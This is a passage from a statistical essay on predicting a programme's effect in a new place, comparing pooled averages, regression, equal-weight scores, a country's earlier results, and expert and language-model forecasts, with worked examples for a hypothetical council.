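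With ten games per condition instead of one, about twenty pairs might have been enough. But those twenty pairs would have required 400 games, while eighty pairs with one game per condition require only 160. This supports the researchers' decision to run many different combinations once each. For the same treatment and covariates, the number of pairs needed can range from about twenty to about eighty, depending only on how precisely researchers measure each context. This estimate assumes that the noise is similar in all games, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

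The final version of the study, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026), appeared in *Science*. Its participants came from two online platforms and followed the same procedure, and the researchers expect predictions to be harder when the population also varies. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), Abdullah Almaatouq, one of the researchers, warns that these games differ greatly from settings such as vaccination or recycling. He advises policymakers to run an experiment of this kind in the setting they care about.

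### What separates the successes from the failures

| Evidence base | Reference contexts | Covariates | Methods | Error measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang violence prevention, student mentoring | Other sites in the same trial | Students, schools, programme, control condition | Average, lasso, BART | Typical error | Accurate with all three methods |
| Charter schools, teacher preparation | Other sites in the same trial | The same four kinds | Average, lasso, BART | Typical error | Above 0.04 standard deviations; BART usually best |
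| Development programmes | 5 to 36 studies in ten examples | None | Random-effects model | Correct sign; size of error | Right sign 61% of the time; size wrong by about 249% |
| Virtual reality for ADHD | 11 studies with 45 effects | Features of samples, contexts and programmes | Average, ridge regression | Typical error | 1.11 for the average, 1.15 and 1.16 for the models |
| Psychology experiments, adjusted | 1 site | Individual characteristics | Two methods of adjustment | Coverage of 95% intervals | Too low |
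| Psychology experiments, allowing for unrecorded differences | 1 site | Individual characteristics | Interval based on recorded differences | Coverage of 95% intervals | 95% for most hypotheses |
| Punishment in public goods games | 150 pairs of games | Features of the game, result without punishment | Elastic net | Typical error | 4.5 points, against 6.6 for the mean |

Predictions were not consistently better in the projects with more contexts. In the psychology projects, one reference site was enough for an interval with the right coverage. But 51 published studies of infants were too few for a regression to predict better than the average, and 111 energy trials might still have given a biased national prediction.

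When effects barely vary across sites, the average predicts the effect at a new site well, and a handful of sites may be enough. The sign alone is also easy to predict when the average effect is large compared with how much effects vary across sites, as with bed nets and malaria. Neither prediction requires a model of why effects differ. However, results from a few sites rarely show whether effects vary little.

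In the table, only the game study has a covariate model that predicts clearly better than its benchmark. Its researchers had advantages that governments lack. They controlled the features they thought might matter, so they could record them without error and vary them independently. They also chose the new games at random from the same range of possibilities as the old ones. The school trials had many covariates too, but their researchers had to take the schools as they were and may not have recorded important differences between them.

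Alsobay and colleagues shuffled the values of one feature at a time in the 20 new combinations. Shuffling whether players could communicate raised the elastic net's error by 60%, to about 7.2 points. That is worse than predicting the mean, so one wrong covariate was enough to cancel the benefit of 150 reference contexts. A model trained without that feature would probably do somewhat better than one given false values for it.

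## When rules of thumb are enough

Covariate models rarely beat the average clearly, so a decision-maker might ask when to skip the modelling. Two lines of research seem to conflict on this. Dehejia and colleagues found that rules of thumb were somewhat reliable only once the evidence base was large, and that they fell furthest behind the model when there were few samples. Psychologists who study simple decision rules, however, have found that they beat fitted models mainly when data are scarce.

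The two groups mean different things by rules of thumb. Both rules in the census study copy the effect from the nearest sample, while the psychologists' rules mostly add up several features with equal weights or rely on a single good one. In *Homo Heuristicus*, a review of this research, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) even class copying the nearest case as one of the complex methods they compare with simple rules. When the task was to predict which of two cities had more inhabitants, a rule that relied on one informative feature beat a nearest-neighbour method at every sample size.

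### How near is the nearest case?

A nearest-case rule needs a sample that is close to the target in every feature that changes the effect. Suppose only unemployment matters and fifty towns are spread evenly between the lowest and highest rates. Neighbouring towns then differ by about 2% of the range. If the share of manufacturing jobs also matters, the same fifty towns have to cover a square instead of a line, and the gap grows to about 14% of the range in each direction.

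In general, if $K$ samples are spread evenly over $d$ features, the distance between neighbours is roughly

$$K^{-1/d}$$

of each feature's range. Halving the distance therefore takes $2^d$ times as many samples.

| Features that change the effect | Gap between neighbours with 50 samples | Samples needed to halve the gap | Samples needed for a gap of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2 times as many | 10 |
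| 2 | 14% | 4 times as many | 100 |
| 3 | 27% | 8 times as many | 1,000 |
| 5 | 46% | 32 times as many | 100,000 |

With five relevant features, even the nearest of fifty towns is far from the target. Matches can be closer in real data than in the table, because features such as income, education and fertility tend to be correlated, so five recorded features may behave more like two or three independent ones. But real contexts also cluster, which leaves some targets with no close neighbour. If the distance includes irrelevant features, a town can look close because it matches on things that don't matter.

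The census study's geographical rules avoid the problem by replacing all the features with one, the distance in kilometres. This works only if neighbouring countries are alike in whatever changes the effect. The study's regression of the fertility errors on distance can hardly show whether they are, because the errors within each pair of censuses are nearly opposite and cancel at any distance. Distance would therefore explain practically none of the variation, as the study found, even if neighbouring countries were alike. A regression of the absolute error on distance would be a fair test.

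If $v^2$ is the variance of measured effects, copying the effect from even a perfectly matched sample has an expected squared error of $2(1-R^2)v^2$, as the earlier comparison with regression showed. Averaging the $m$ nearest samples reduces the 2 to $1+1/m$, or 1.2 for five samples. But the fifth-nearest sample is further away than the nearest, so averaging also requires a fairly dense set of samples.

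### A country's own past

In the census study, the geographical rule improved markedly when it could use a country's own earlier censuses. Dehejia and colleagues take this as a sign that differences between countries matter a lot. A country usually resembles its recent past in religion, family law, housing and many other things that change slowly, including things nobody recorded. A single earlier census can therefore be close in all the relevant features, however many there are.

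Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the effects measured in the same country at two dates. Copying the earlier effect gives an expected squared error of $2(1-\rho)v^2$, so it beats a well-estimated pooled average if $\rho$ is above about 0.5. With $\rho = 0.8$, the typical error is $0.63v$. A match from another country would do as well only if the match were perfect and the recorded covariates explained 80% of the variance. Income per person explains about 15% in the census data.

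It is slightly better still to pull the earlier effect towards the mean of all countries:

$$\text{prediction} = \text{mean} + \rho\,(\text{earlier effect} - \text{mean}).$$

The expected squared error is then $(1-\rho^2)v^2$. When $\rho$ is 0.8, the typical error falls only from $0.63v$ to $0.60v$. When $\rho$ is 0.5, it falls from $v$ to $0.87v$, so an earlier result can be useful even when, used alone, it predicts no better than the pooled average.

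An earlier result can also go out of date, as Venezuela's did between 1990 and 2001. Dehejia and colleagues point out that a country's censuses are sometimes more than a decade apart, in which case a recent result from elsewhere could be the better guide. Most governments considering a new programme have no earlier result of their own unless they ran a pilot.

### Why an average can work with few samples

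Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the success of simple rules by splitting a method's expected squared error into three parts:

$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is the error that would remain if we averaged the method's predictions over many possible data sets. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one data set to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

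They illustrate this with daily temperatures in an invented place, where the true pattern over the year is a cubic curve. They fit polynomials of different degrees to 30 noisy observations and test them against the true pattern. A quadratic is biased because it can't take the right shape. It still predicts better than a degree-10 polynomial, which could take the right shape but also fits the noise.

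The pooled average is even more rigid, since it predicts the same effect everywhere. Its bias for a given town can be large, but its variance is small and shrinks in proportion to $1/K$. A nearest-case rule becomes less biased as the samples get denser, but most of its variance remains because each prediction still uses a single result. So the pooled average does about as well as it ever will with ten or so samples, while a nearest-case rule can keep improving well beyond that.

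### Adding up covariates with equal weights

An equal-weight rule uses covariates without estimating how much each one matters. To predict a treatment effect, an analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a few covariates and write down in advance whether each one should raise or lower the effect.
2. Standardise each covariate, so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the contexts.
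3. Reverse the sign of those expected to lower the effect, and add them all up to get a score for each context.
4. Fit a straight line through the measured effects and the scores, and read off the prediction for the target.

Psychologists often stop at the third step because they only need a ranking, for instance of university applicants. A council needs an amount in dollars, so it also has to estimate the slope of the line, which is one coefficient however many covariates are in the score.

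Equal weights lose little accuracy. If the best prediction is $X + 2Y$, where $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated covariates, the sum $X + Y$ has a correlation of 0.95 with it. If the best weights explained 30% of the variance in effects, equal weights would explain 27%. They would explain about 29% if the two covariates had a correlation of 0.5. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, proved that the loss is small under quite general conditions.

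The break-even formula for covariate models also shows when a full regression should predict better than the score. The table assumes five covariates that, with the best weights, explain 30% of the variance.

| Variance explained by the equal-weight score | Contexts at which the regression overtakes it | Contexts per covariate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 4 |
| 20% | 35 | 7 |
| 25% | 63 | 13 |
| 28% | 147 | 29 |
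| 29.4% | about 500 | 100 |

The number of experiments needed depends heavily on how close the best weights are to being equal. If they are very close, estimating them by regression gains almost nothing, and it takes many experiments to make the errors in the coefficients as small as the differences between the weights.

### From 10 observations per predictor to 100

Published advice on when to use regression instead of equal weights varies about as much as the figures in the table. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth studied the question in 1975. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton's summary of this early work, equal weights did well when there were ten or fewer observations per predictor, the predictors were correlated with one another, and a linear model explained no more than half the variance. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, puts the turning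 point at 15 or 20 observations per predictor.

Dawes gives examples where regression predicted better than equal weights and others where it predicted worse. One task was to predict from 11 questionnaire scores whether doctors would later diagnose 861 psychiatric patients with a psychosis or a neurosis. Regression predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the diagnosis, against 0.34 for equal weights. For 90 graduate students in Illinois, with ten predictors of their first-year grades, equal weights were slightly ahead, at 0.60 against 0.57. They were further ahead for 111 students in Oregon, at 0.48 against 0.38, although there were only three predictors.

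These comparisons were a little unfair to regression. The Oregon weights, for instance, came from half of the students. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a later set of 20 studies that tested both methods on data left out of the fit. Each task was to choose between two options, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression fitted the known data better, but equal weights predicted better on average. A rule called take-the-best did better still. It checks the features in order of how often each one points to the right answer, and decides by the first one that differs between the two options. It used 2.4 features on average, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods.

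Dana and Dawes (2004) went much further in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*. They drew small samples from large real and artificial data sets, estimated weights from each sample, and used those weights to predict the whole data set. They concluded that social scientists should avoid regression weights unless they have more than 100 observations per predictor or an unusually small error. With five covariates, that would mean more than 500 contexts.

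Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, partially replicated these simulations and came to the opposite conclusion. When parameters were limited to a range plausible for the social sciences, equal weights could perform quite differently from what Dana and Dawes reported. Nelson recommends ordinary regression except in the rare cases where researchers already know a lot about how the parameters are related.

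A threshold of 100 implies that equal weights lose almost nothing, as in the last row of the table. That may be true of school grades and test scores that all measure roughly the same ability, but it need not be true of the features of a town.

#### Portfolios and gambles

Investors face a similar choice between dividing their money equally among the available assets and estimating each asset's expected return and risk to compute the best split. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 models of the second kind with an equal split on seven data sets. None was consistently better in return for the risk taken, in the value of that return to a cautious investor, or in the amount of trading required. They calculate that the basic model would need more than 3,000 months of data on 25 American assets to outperform an equal split, while investors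 typically use 120.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the study on updated data in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and found that equal shares were still hard to beat. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* (2016) argues for a middle course of estimating each asset's risk but ignoring how the assets move together. With 25 assets, this avoids estimating 300 correlations. Take-the-best simplifies in the same way, since it orders the features without considering how they overlap.

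The portfolio results are more useful as a warning about estimation error than as a guide to sample sizes, because choosing shares for 25 assets requires estimating 350 quantities, far more than a council would estimate to predict one effect.

Simple methods can also lose their advantage to flexible ones as data accumulate. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues used results from nearly 10,000 choice problems to test models of how people choose between gambles. Models built on psychological theory predicted best when trained on a small part of the data, but flexible neural networks overtook them when trained on much more of it. Theory limits the patterns a model can fit, as equal weights do.

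In 2024, Tobias Thomas and colleagues compared Peterson's data, collected online, with choices from a laboratory study. The online participants seemed to choose more randomly, and a network trained on one set of choices learned patterns that did not fully carry over to the other. Combining a network with an explicit model of that randomness gave the best transfer from the laboratory to the online data. Thousands of choice problems did not remove the difference between the two groups of participants, just as 111 energy trials did not remove the selection bias among participating utilities.

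### Was the contest fair?

One common objection is that ordinary regression is easy to beat. Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, compared it with equal weights and with ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients. Shrinkage helps most when covariates are highly correlated. In one example, the true coefficients are 2, 3 and 5, and the correlations between covariates are above 0.9. Ordinary regression gives standardised coefficients of 0.82, −0.62 and 0.77, so the second has the wrong sign. A small amount of shrinkage changes them to 0.30, 0.09 and 0.55, which all have the correct sign.

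In Newman's simulations, ridge regression always predicted better than ordinary regression. Equal weights beat both only when there were fewer than about 50 observations and the true coefficients were all positive and fairly similar.

Even ordinary regression did well in another of Newman's simulations, which had three predictors. The table gives the average squared error on new data. The shares in the first column follow from the correlations and noise Newman put into the simulation.

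| Variance the predictors can explain | Method | 25 observations | 50 observations | 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | Equal weights | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| | Regression | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 61% | Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| | Regression | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 42% | Equal weights | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| | Regression | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Newman considers the noise in the last case unrealistically severe. The same noise would be mild for treatment effects, since covariates that explained 42% of the variation between contexts would be unusually good. The results therefore favour regression partly because the simulated outcomes are so predictable. They also show that when equal weights predict better than regression, the difference may be very small.

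One defence of simple rules is that equal weights are an extreme form of shrinkage. *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"*, a 2018 post on the statistics blog Minimally Sufficient, makes this point and criticises Dana and Dawes for not explaining their results this way. Ridge regression pulls the coefficients towards zero, while an equal-weight rule fixes them at the same value. An analyst with good reasons to expect similar weights could also pull the coefficients towards each other, so that data from more contexts can correct the rule. However, it is hard to choose the amount of shrinkage with few contexts, and ridge regression did worse than a plain average in the virtual-reality trials.

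Researchers may also have tried many rules and reported the one that happened to win. This is less likely in the 20 studies, because ten of the data sets came from a textbook on regression and nobody had selected them to make regression look bad. Nick Chater and colleagues found that take-the-best lost its lead over neural networks and other complex methods once the training data covered more than 40% of the cities. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that this test included the cities used for training, which rewards overfitting. When Brighton tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best led at all sample sizes.

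But no rule predicts best in every environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which take-the-best had no bias but still predicted less accurately than a version that took the overlap between features into account. An analyst therefore needs grounds for choosing a rule before seeing how it performs. These can include the number of contexts per covariate and the correlations among covariates, because both are known before anyone looks at the effects. It is harder to judge in advance how much the covariates explain.

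#### Who knows the signs?

Equal weighting requires knowing the direction of each covariate's influence. Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing the right features and knowing these directions, but bad at combining the features, which a simple sum does better. For example, an admissions committee can be confident that better grades predict better results.

It is much less obvious what changes a treatment effect. High unemployment might make job training more valuable, because people without skills have little chance of finding work, or useless, because there are no vacancies. An expert who predicts earnings accurately could still misjudge how unemployment changes the effect of training.

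Estimating the signs from the data is risky with few contexts. If a covariate has a true correlation of 0.3 with the effect, the estimated correlation has the wrong sign about 21% of the time with ten contexts, 10% with twenty, and almost never with a hundred. For five unrelated covariates like this, the chance of at least one wrong sign is about 70% with ten contexts and 40% with twenty. It is usually better to leave a covariate out of the score if its direction is in doubt.

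### Choosing a rule with 4, 20 and 100 samples

Suppose the council of Denholm can draw on trials in 4, 20 or 100 other towns. The effects average \$700 with a standard deviation of \$500, and the trials are large enough that we can ignore sampling noise. Five covariates would explain 30% of the variance with the best weights and 25% with equal weights. Unemployment alone explains 15%. The result of any earlier trial in Denholm would have a correlation of 0.8 with the present effect. The table gives the typical error of each rule, using the formulas above and in earlier sections.

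| Rule | 4 towns | 20 towns | 100 towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | \$559 | \$512 | \$502 |
| Line fitted to unemployment | \$729 | \$486 | \$466 |
| Line fitted to the equal-weight score | \$685 | \$457 | \$437 |
| Ordinary regression on five covariates | Impossible | \$504 | \$432 |
| Regression with the best shrinkage | Not covered by the formula | \$470 | \$430 |
| Copying another town that matches perfectly | \$592 | \$592 | \$592 |
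| Copying Denholm's earlier trial | \$316 | \$316 | \$316 |

With four towns, the council should use the pooled average. It predicts better than a perfect match from another town, and four towns are unlikely to include such a match. Keeping only a quarter of the fitted slope would reduce the score's error to about \$541, slightly below the pooled average's error, but the council would already have to know how informative the score is. Minimally Sufficient suggests that analysts with so little data should use all of it to evaluate a rule and none to fit one. The council could do this by measuring how far each of the four effects lies from the average of the other three. The result will be rough, but it might stop the council from treating \$700 as a safe forecast.

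With twenty towns, the equal-weight score is the best choice if the council is confident about the signs. If Denholm's score is 2 and each point adds \$75 to the effect, the line predicts \$850. The best shrinkage keeps about 85% of the slope, which lowers the prediction to \$828. If the council is unsure of the signs but has some reason to expect unemployment to matter, a line fitted to unemployment is a reasonable alternative. Ordinary regression on all five covariates hardly improves on the average.

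The council should make this choice before comparing the rules on left-out towns. The score's error is \$55 smaller than the average's, but individual errors vary so much that a test on twenty towns would favour the wrong rule roughly one time in six. If the council also tried several versions of the score, the winner could easily have come first by luck. The test is more useful for catching a serious failure, such as a score that does much worse than the average.

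With a hundred towns, regression with shrinkage does better than the simpler score by \$7, which is too small a difference to matter for most decisions. The case for regression is stronger if some covariates matter much more than others, because the score's equal weights then perform worse. A hundred towns are also enough for left-out tests to distinguish reliably between the score and the pooled average.

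Copying the single nearest town is still a poor choice. With five relevant features, even a hundred towns are about 40% of each feature's range apart. If only two features matter, the gap is about 10%, and averaging the nearest five or ten towns becomes a serious option. Averaging doesn't require the effect to follow a straight line, so it could beat the regression if, for example, training helps at moderate unemployment but not when unemployment is very low or very high.

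## Expert and language-model forecasts when experiments are few

With trials in only four other towns, the council of Denholm can do little better than predict the average effect in those trials. It could also ask economists or a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, to forecast what a trial in Denholm would find. Both can draw on what people have written about hundreds of other experiments, which a pooled average of four trials leaves out.

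### What a forecast is worth in studies

The error formula for the pooled average lets us express a forecast's accuracy as a number of studies. Let $f$ be the forecast's typical error, compared with the true effect. The forecast is as accurate as the average of $K^*$ studies, where

$$K^* = \frac{t^2+s^2}{f^2-t^2}.$$

The table uses the earlier examples, with sampling noise of $s = 0.01$ and effects that either vary widely between contexts or hardly vary.

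| Forecast's typical error | Worth in studies, t = 0.03 | Worth in studies, t = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| 0.035 | 3 | 0.09 |
| 0.031 | 16 | 0.11 |
| 0.010 | More than any number | 1.2 |
| 0.005 | More than any number | 7 |

When $t$ is 0.03, a forecast with a typical error below 0.030 is more accurate than the average of any number of unadjusted studies, because that average's typical error can't fall below 0.030. When effects hardly vary, the same forecast provides only as much information as a small fraction of one study. Forecasts are therefore most useful for treatments whose effects differ a lot from place to place.

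*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) defines a similar measure for predictions about individuals. A language model's equivalent sample size is the number of observations that a conventional method needs to predict as accurately as the model. In an American household survey, it ranges from about 20 people for hourly wages to about 600 for homeownership. These sample sizes count people in one country, so they can't be converted into a number of contexts. Both this measure and $K^*$ depend on the method used for comparison. For example, if covariates explained half the variance in effects, the floor would fall to 0.021, and a forecast with an error of 0.025 would be equivalent to only a limited number of studies.

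### How well experts predict experiments

In 2018, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published a test in which 208 academics predicted how much online workers would type under 15 treatments, such as small payments or donations to charity. The academics first saw the results for three levels of pay. Unpaid workers scored about 1,520 points on average and the best-paid group about 2,175. Individual academics' forecasts were off by 169 points on average. The mean of all their forecasts was off by 94 points and was more accurate than 96% of the individuals.

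Averaging experts' forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel, but errors that most experts share remain. Asking more experts is therefore a bit like adding people to a trial in one town, because both reduce only one source of error.

Researchers can now collect such forecasts on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that lists 150 studies and 76,313 predictions. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of its first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was quite predictive of the result. Academics were more accurate than other people, though expertise in the study's field made no difference. More confident forecasters were less accurate. The council would probably do better to average several academics' forecasts than to rely on one confident specialist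 in job training. DellaVigna and Vivalt also recommend shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to accurate forecasters.

### Ranking treatments and predicting their size

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), an early test of language-model forecasts, covered 70 survey experiments with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 American participants. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond to each experiment's materials, then calculated the effects from the simulated answers. These predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

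Forecasts can correlate highly with the true effects and still get their sizes wrong. If three treatments have effects of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 and the forecasts are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.18, the correlation is perfect, but every forecast is three times too large. With a correlation of 0.85, even the best rescaling leaves a typical error of about 53% of the effects' standard deviation, and finding that rescaling requires experimental results.

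Because language models tend to overestimate effects, some researchers propose using them only to find the best of several treatments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that such a ranking is less precise than it looks. If two treatments have true effects of 0.04 and 0.05, and each forecast has an independent typical error of 0.035, the forecasts put the treatments in the right order only 58% of the time.

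The correlation of 0.85 is also across different treatments in one country. A model could correctly predict that cash payments usually have larger effects than reminders and still be unable to predict where cash payments work best. Denholm's council has already chosen its treatment, so it needs predictions of how that treatment's effect varies from place to place.

### Forecasts from study plans

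The most thorough recent test is Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, in which language models predicted the size of each effect and a range for it. Vivalt gave the models the plans that researchers had registered before their studies, but no internet access. After Vivalt removed results that did not match the plans closely enough, 1,459 effects from 36 papers remained, nearly all from randomised experiments.

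The table covers the 21 papers released since May 2026, the only ones recent enough to test GPT-6 Astra. Errors are in standard deviations of the outcome, and each paper counts equally. The last column shows the error after subtracting the sampling noise in the measured effects, for the 19 papers where this is possible.

| Forecast | Typical error | Typical error without sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
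| Zero for every effect | 0.200 | 0.196 |
| Mean effect in the other papers | 0.187 | 0.180 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.173 | 0.157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.153 | 0.127 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.153 | 0.126 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.146 | 0.120 |

All the models beat both simple rules, and apart from GPT-5.1 they are about equally good. Astra's median absolute error is 0.053, much less than its typical error, because a few papers with large errors dominate the squared errors. Even 0.053 is a large error for some decisions, since it exceeds the benchmark of 0.04 from Olsen and colleagues' school trials.

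The forecast effects are roughly the right size on average. Where Astra's forecast is 0.10 higher, the measured effect is about 0.086 higher, so its forecasts need to be shrunk only slightly. The ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained between 75% and 83% for five of the six models, and 65% for GPT-5.1. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, whereas the human forecasters' confidence was a misleading guide to their accuracy.

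#### How many studies are these forecasts worth?

These errors are hard to convert into an equivalent number of studies. In the example with $t = 0.03$, the outcome is a probability. If about half of people have the outcome, an error of 0.12 standard deviations is 6 percentage points, or 0.06, which makes the forecast worth less than half a study. But the effects in Vivalt's sample are larger than in the example. If forecast errors shrink in proportion to the effects, the typical error would be about 0.031, and the forecast would be worth about twenty studies.

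The mean of the other papers isn't a helpful comparison because it averages unrelated treatments. Vivalt's 2020 study of development programmes provides a more relevant one. Vivalt predicts the result of each study from the average of the other studies of the same programme. Once the effects in the two collections are rescaled to similar sizes, the squared error for programmes with at least five studies is about 0.047. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 have a squared error of about 0.032 on the papers released since February, roughly 31% lower.

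More studies would probably not close that gap. If all studies are equally noisy, averaging an unlimited number instead of $K$ reduces the squared error by a share of $1/(K+1)$, which is at most a fifth when $K$ is four or more. Taken at face value, the models therefore predicted better than an average of any number of unadjusted studies would have. But the models predicted different treatments from those in the 2020 collection, and the models' treatments may have been easier to predict. Astra's advantage is larger, but it is based on fewer papers and is not statistically significant. A fair test would have the model and the pooled average predict the same targets.

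### Excluding results the model has already seen

A language model may appear to forecast a result that was in its training data. Developers publish a cut-off date for each model's data, so researchers can test the model on later results. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy remained high for unpublished studies.

Results often circulate before a paper is released, so the release date doesn't always show whether a model could have seen them. Vivalt searched for seminar abstracts, slides and news reports, and excluded the whole paper if any result from the experiment had already appeared. Vivalt also asked the models to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the papers in the sample but recalled some for papers excluded because of earlier disclosures. Vivalt then removed up to half of the papers, starting with those that a model had predicted best. The models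 still beat the mean of the remaining papers, so a few leaked results can't explain their success.

Some study plans include pilot results, which amount to a reference sample. Without the three recent papers with pilots, Astra's squared error is still 39% lower than the error from using the mean of the other papers as the forecast. Those three papers supplied 611 of the 862 questions, so there are few independent tests.

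Running new experiments is another way to rule out leaks. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes to test "digital twins", models that use a person's earlier survey answers to imitate that person. The participants also answered the new questions, so the study could compare each person's answers with their twin's.

### Unfamiliar people and treatments

Even when a test uses only results released after the cut-off, the treatments may still be of familiar kinds. Vivalt notes that well-documented studies may be the easiest to predict, and finds that forecasts tend to be more accurate when the plans are longer. A council with only a vague idea for a programme should expect larger errors than those in the table.

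Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, study a problem closer to the council's because they predict the effects of the same treatments in many countries. Their main data cover 59,508 people in 62 countries, from an experiment that tested 11 ways to encourage belief in climate change, support for climate policy and environmental action. Three small, older language models simulated each participant's answers from a profile. The effects they predicted differed from the measured effects by 8.7 to 9.4 percentage points on average, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for regressions fitted to human answers. The experiments were published, but any results that leaked into the models' training data should have made the models look more accurate.

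The errors were largest for action. When Li and Ji reversed the persuasive content of a message, the predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, but those on action changed in no consistent direction. The models also seemed to predict people's actions from their beliefs. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among the participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulations. Forecasts for job training may be similarly unreliable, because its effect depends on what people and employers do. Newer models may do better, as the results from study plans suggest, but those results don't show accuracy by country or type of population.

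The models' accuracy in one country was also a limited guide to their accuracy in another. Differences between countries accounted for 12 to 16% of the variation in the models' errors in the main experiment, and 54% in another experiment with 27 countries and two treatments.

Training a language model on past experiments helps more with studies it has partly seen than with new ones. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) used 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. The trained model's simulated answers matched human answers 26% better in new studies and 71% better in new conditions of a study it had partly seen. Both figures describe answers, and a model that simulates answers better may not predict treatment effects better.

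### Combining a forecast with a few experiments

Suppose the council has a forecast with expected squared error $F^2$ and an estimate from experiments with expected squared error $P^2$. If neither is biased, the best weight on the forecast is

$$w = \frac{P^2 - C}{F^2 + P^2 - 2C},$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the two errors. If the errors are unrelated, $C$ is zero and each source gets a weight proportional to its precision, which is 1 divided by its expected squared error.

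A small pilot in the target town fits this simple case because its error is mostly sampling noise. If the pilot's estimate is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.04, and the forecast is 0.02 with a typical error of 0.035, the forecast gets 57% of the weight. The combined prediction is 0.029, with a typical error of 0.026. After a large local trial with a standard error of 0.01, the same forecast would get only about 8% of the weight.

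Combining a forecast with experiments from elsewhere is more difficult, because both may miss whatever makes the target unusual. With five reference samples and $t = 0.03$, the pooled average has a typical error of 0.033. If the forecaster knows nothing specific about the target, $C$ equals $t^2$ and the best weight on the forecast is 38%. The typical error then falls to 0.032, the same gain as adding three studies. If the forecast's errors are unrelated to what makes the target unusual, the best weight is 47% and the typical error falls to 0.024, which is lower than any number of unadjusted studies could achieve.

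An analyst who wrongly assumes the errors are unrelated would still predict well, since a weight of 47% instead of 38% hardly changes the error. But they would report a typical error of 0.024 instead of the true 0.032, so their prediction interval would be about a quarter too narrow. The same problem arises if the forecaster has already read about the five experiments, because the combined prediction then partly counts them twice.

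If the council runs its own trial, it can use a language model to reduce noise in the estimated effect. The model predicts each participant's outcome, and the analyst includes these predictions as a covariate. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a method that keeps the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are poor. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models*, derive several such methods and provide software for dividing a budget between human data and model predictions.

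### How many experiments does it take to check a forecaster?

Real experiments can correct a forecaster who is consistently too optimistic. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) shows this with artificial data in which the true effect is 0.30 and the model's raw estimate averages about 0.75. Learning how the model's answers relate to human answers removes almost all the error, as long as that relationship also holds for the target.

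An analyst can correct a constant bias with few experiments by subtracting the average of past errors. This improves later forecasts if the squared bias is larger than the squared standard error of that average. If forecasts have a typical error of 0.035 apart from the bias, and each experiment has sampling noise of 0.01, the correction starts to help after about four experiments for a bias of 0.02 and about fourteen for a bias of 0.01.

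If the forecasts are also too spread out or too close together, the analyst can fit a line that predicts the measured effects from the forecasts. Like the equal-weight score, the forecast combines many features of a context into a single covariate. By the break-even formula, the line should beat the pooled average with four experiments if the correlation between forecasts and effects is 0.85, with seven if it is 0.5, and with fourteen if it is 0.3. This correlation is across contexts for the same treatment, and it may be far below the 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found across treatments.

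It takes many more experiments to establish how accurate a forecaster is. The variance of forecast errors is as hard to estimate as the variance of true effects, so an analyst needs fifty results to estimate the typical error to within about 10%. If a forecaster's true typical error is 0.025, it takes close to a hundred results to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 0.030. Both figures assume normally distributed errors and no sampling noise. A few papers in Vivalt's test had very large errors, so the number needed in practice is probably higher.

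These results can come from other treatments, so they are easier to gather than results from fifty trials of one programme. The council could judge a model by its record on dozens of other social programmes, if it has no reason to expect the effect of job training in Denholm to be harder to predict. It should count each experiment once, however many outcomes were measured, because a model's errors within one experiment tend to be related.

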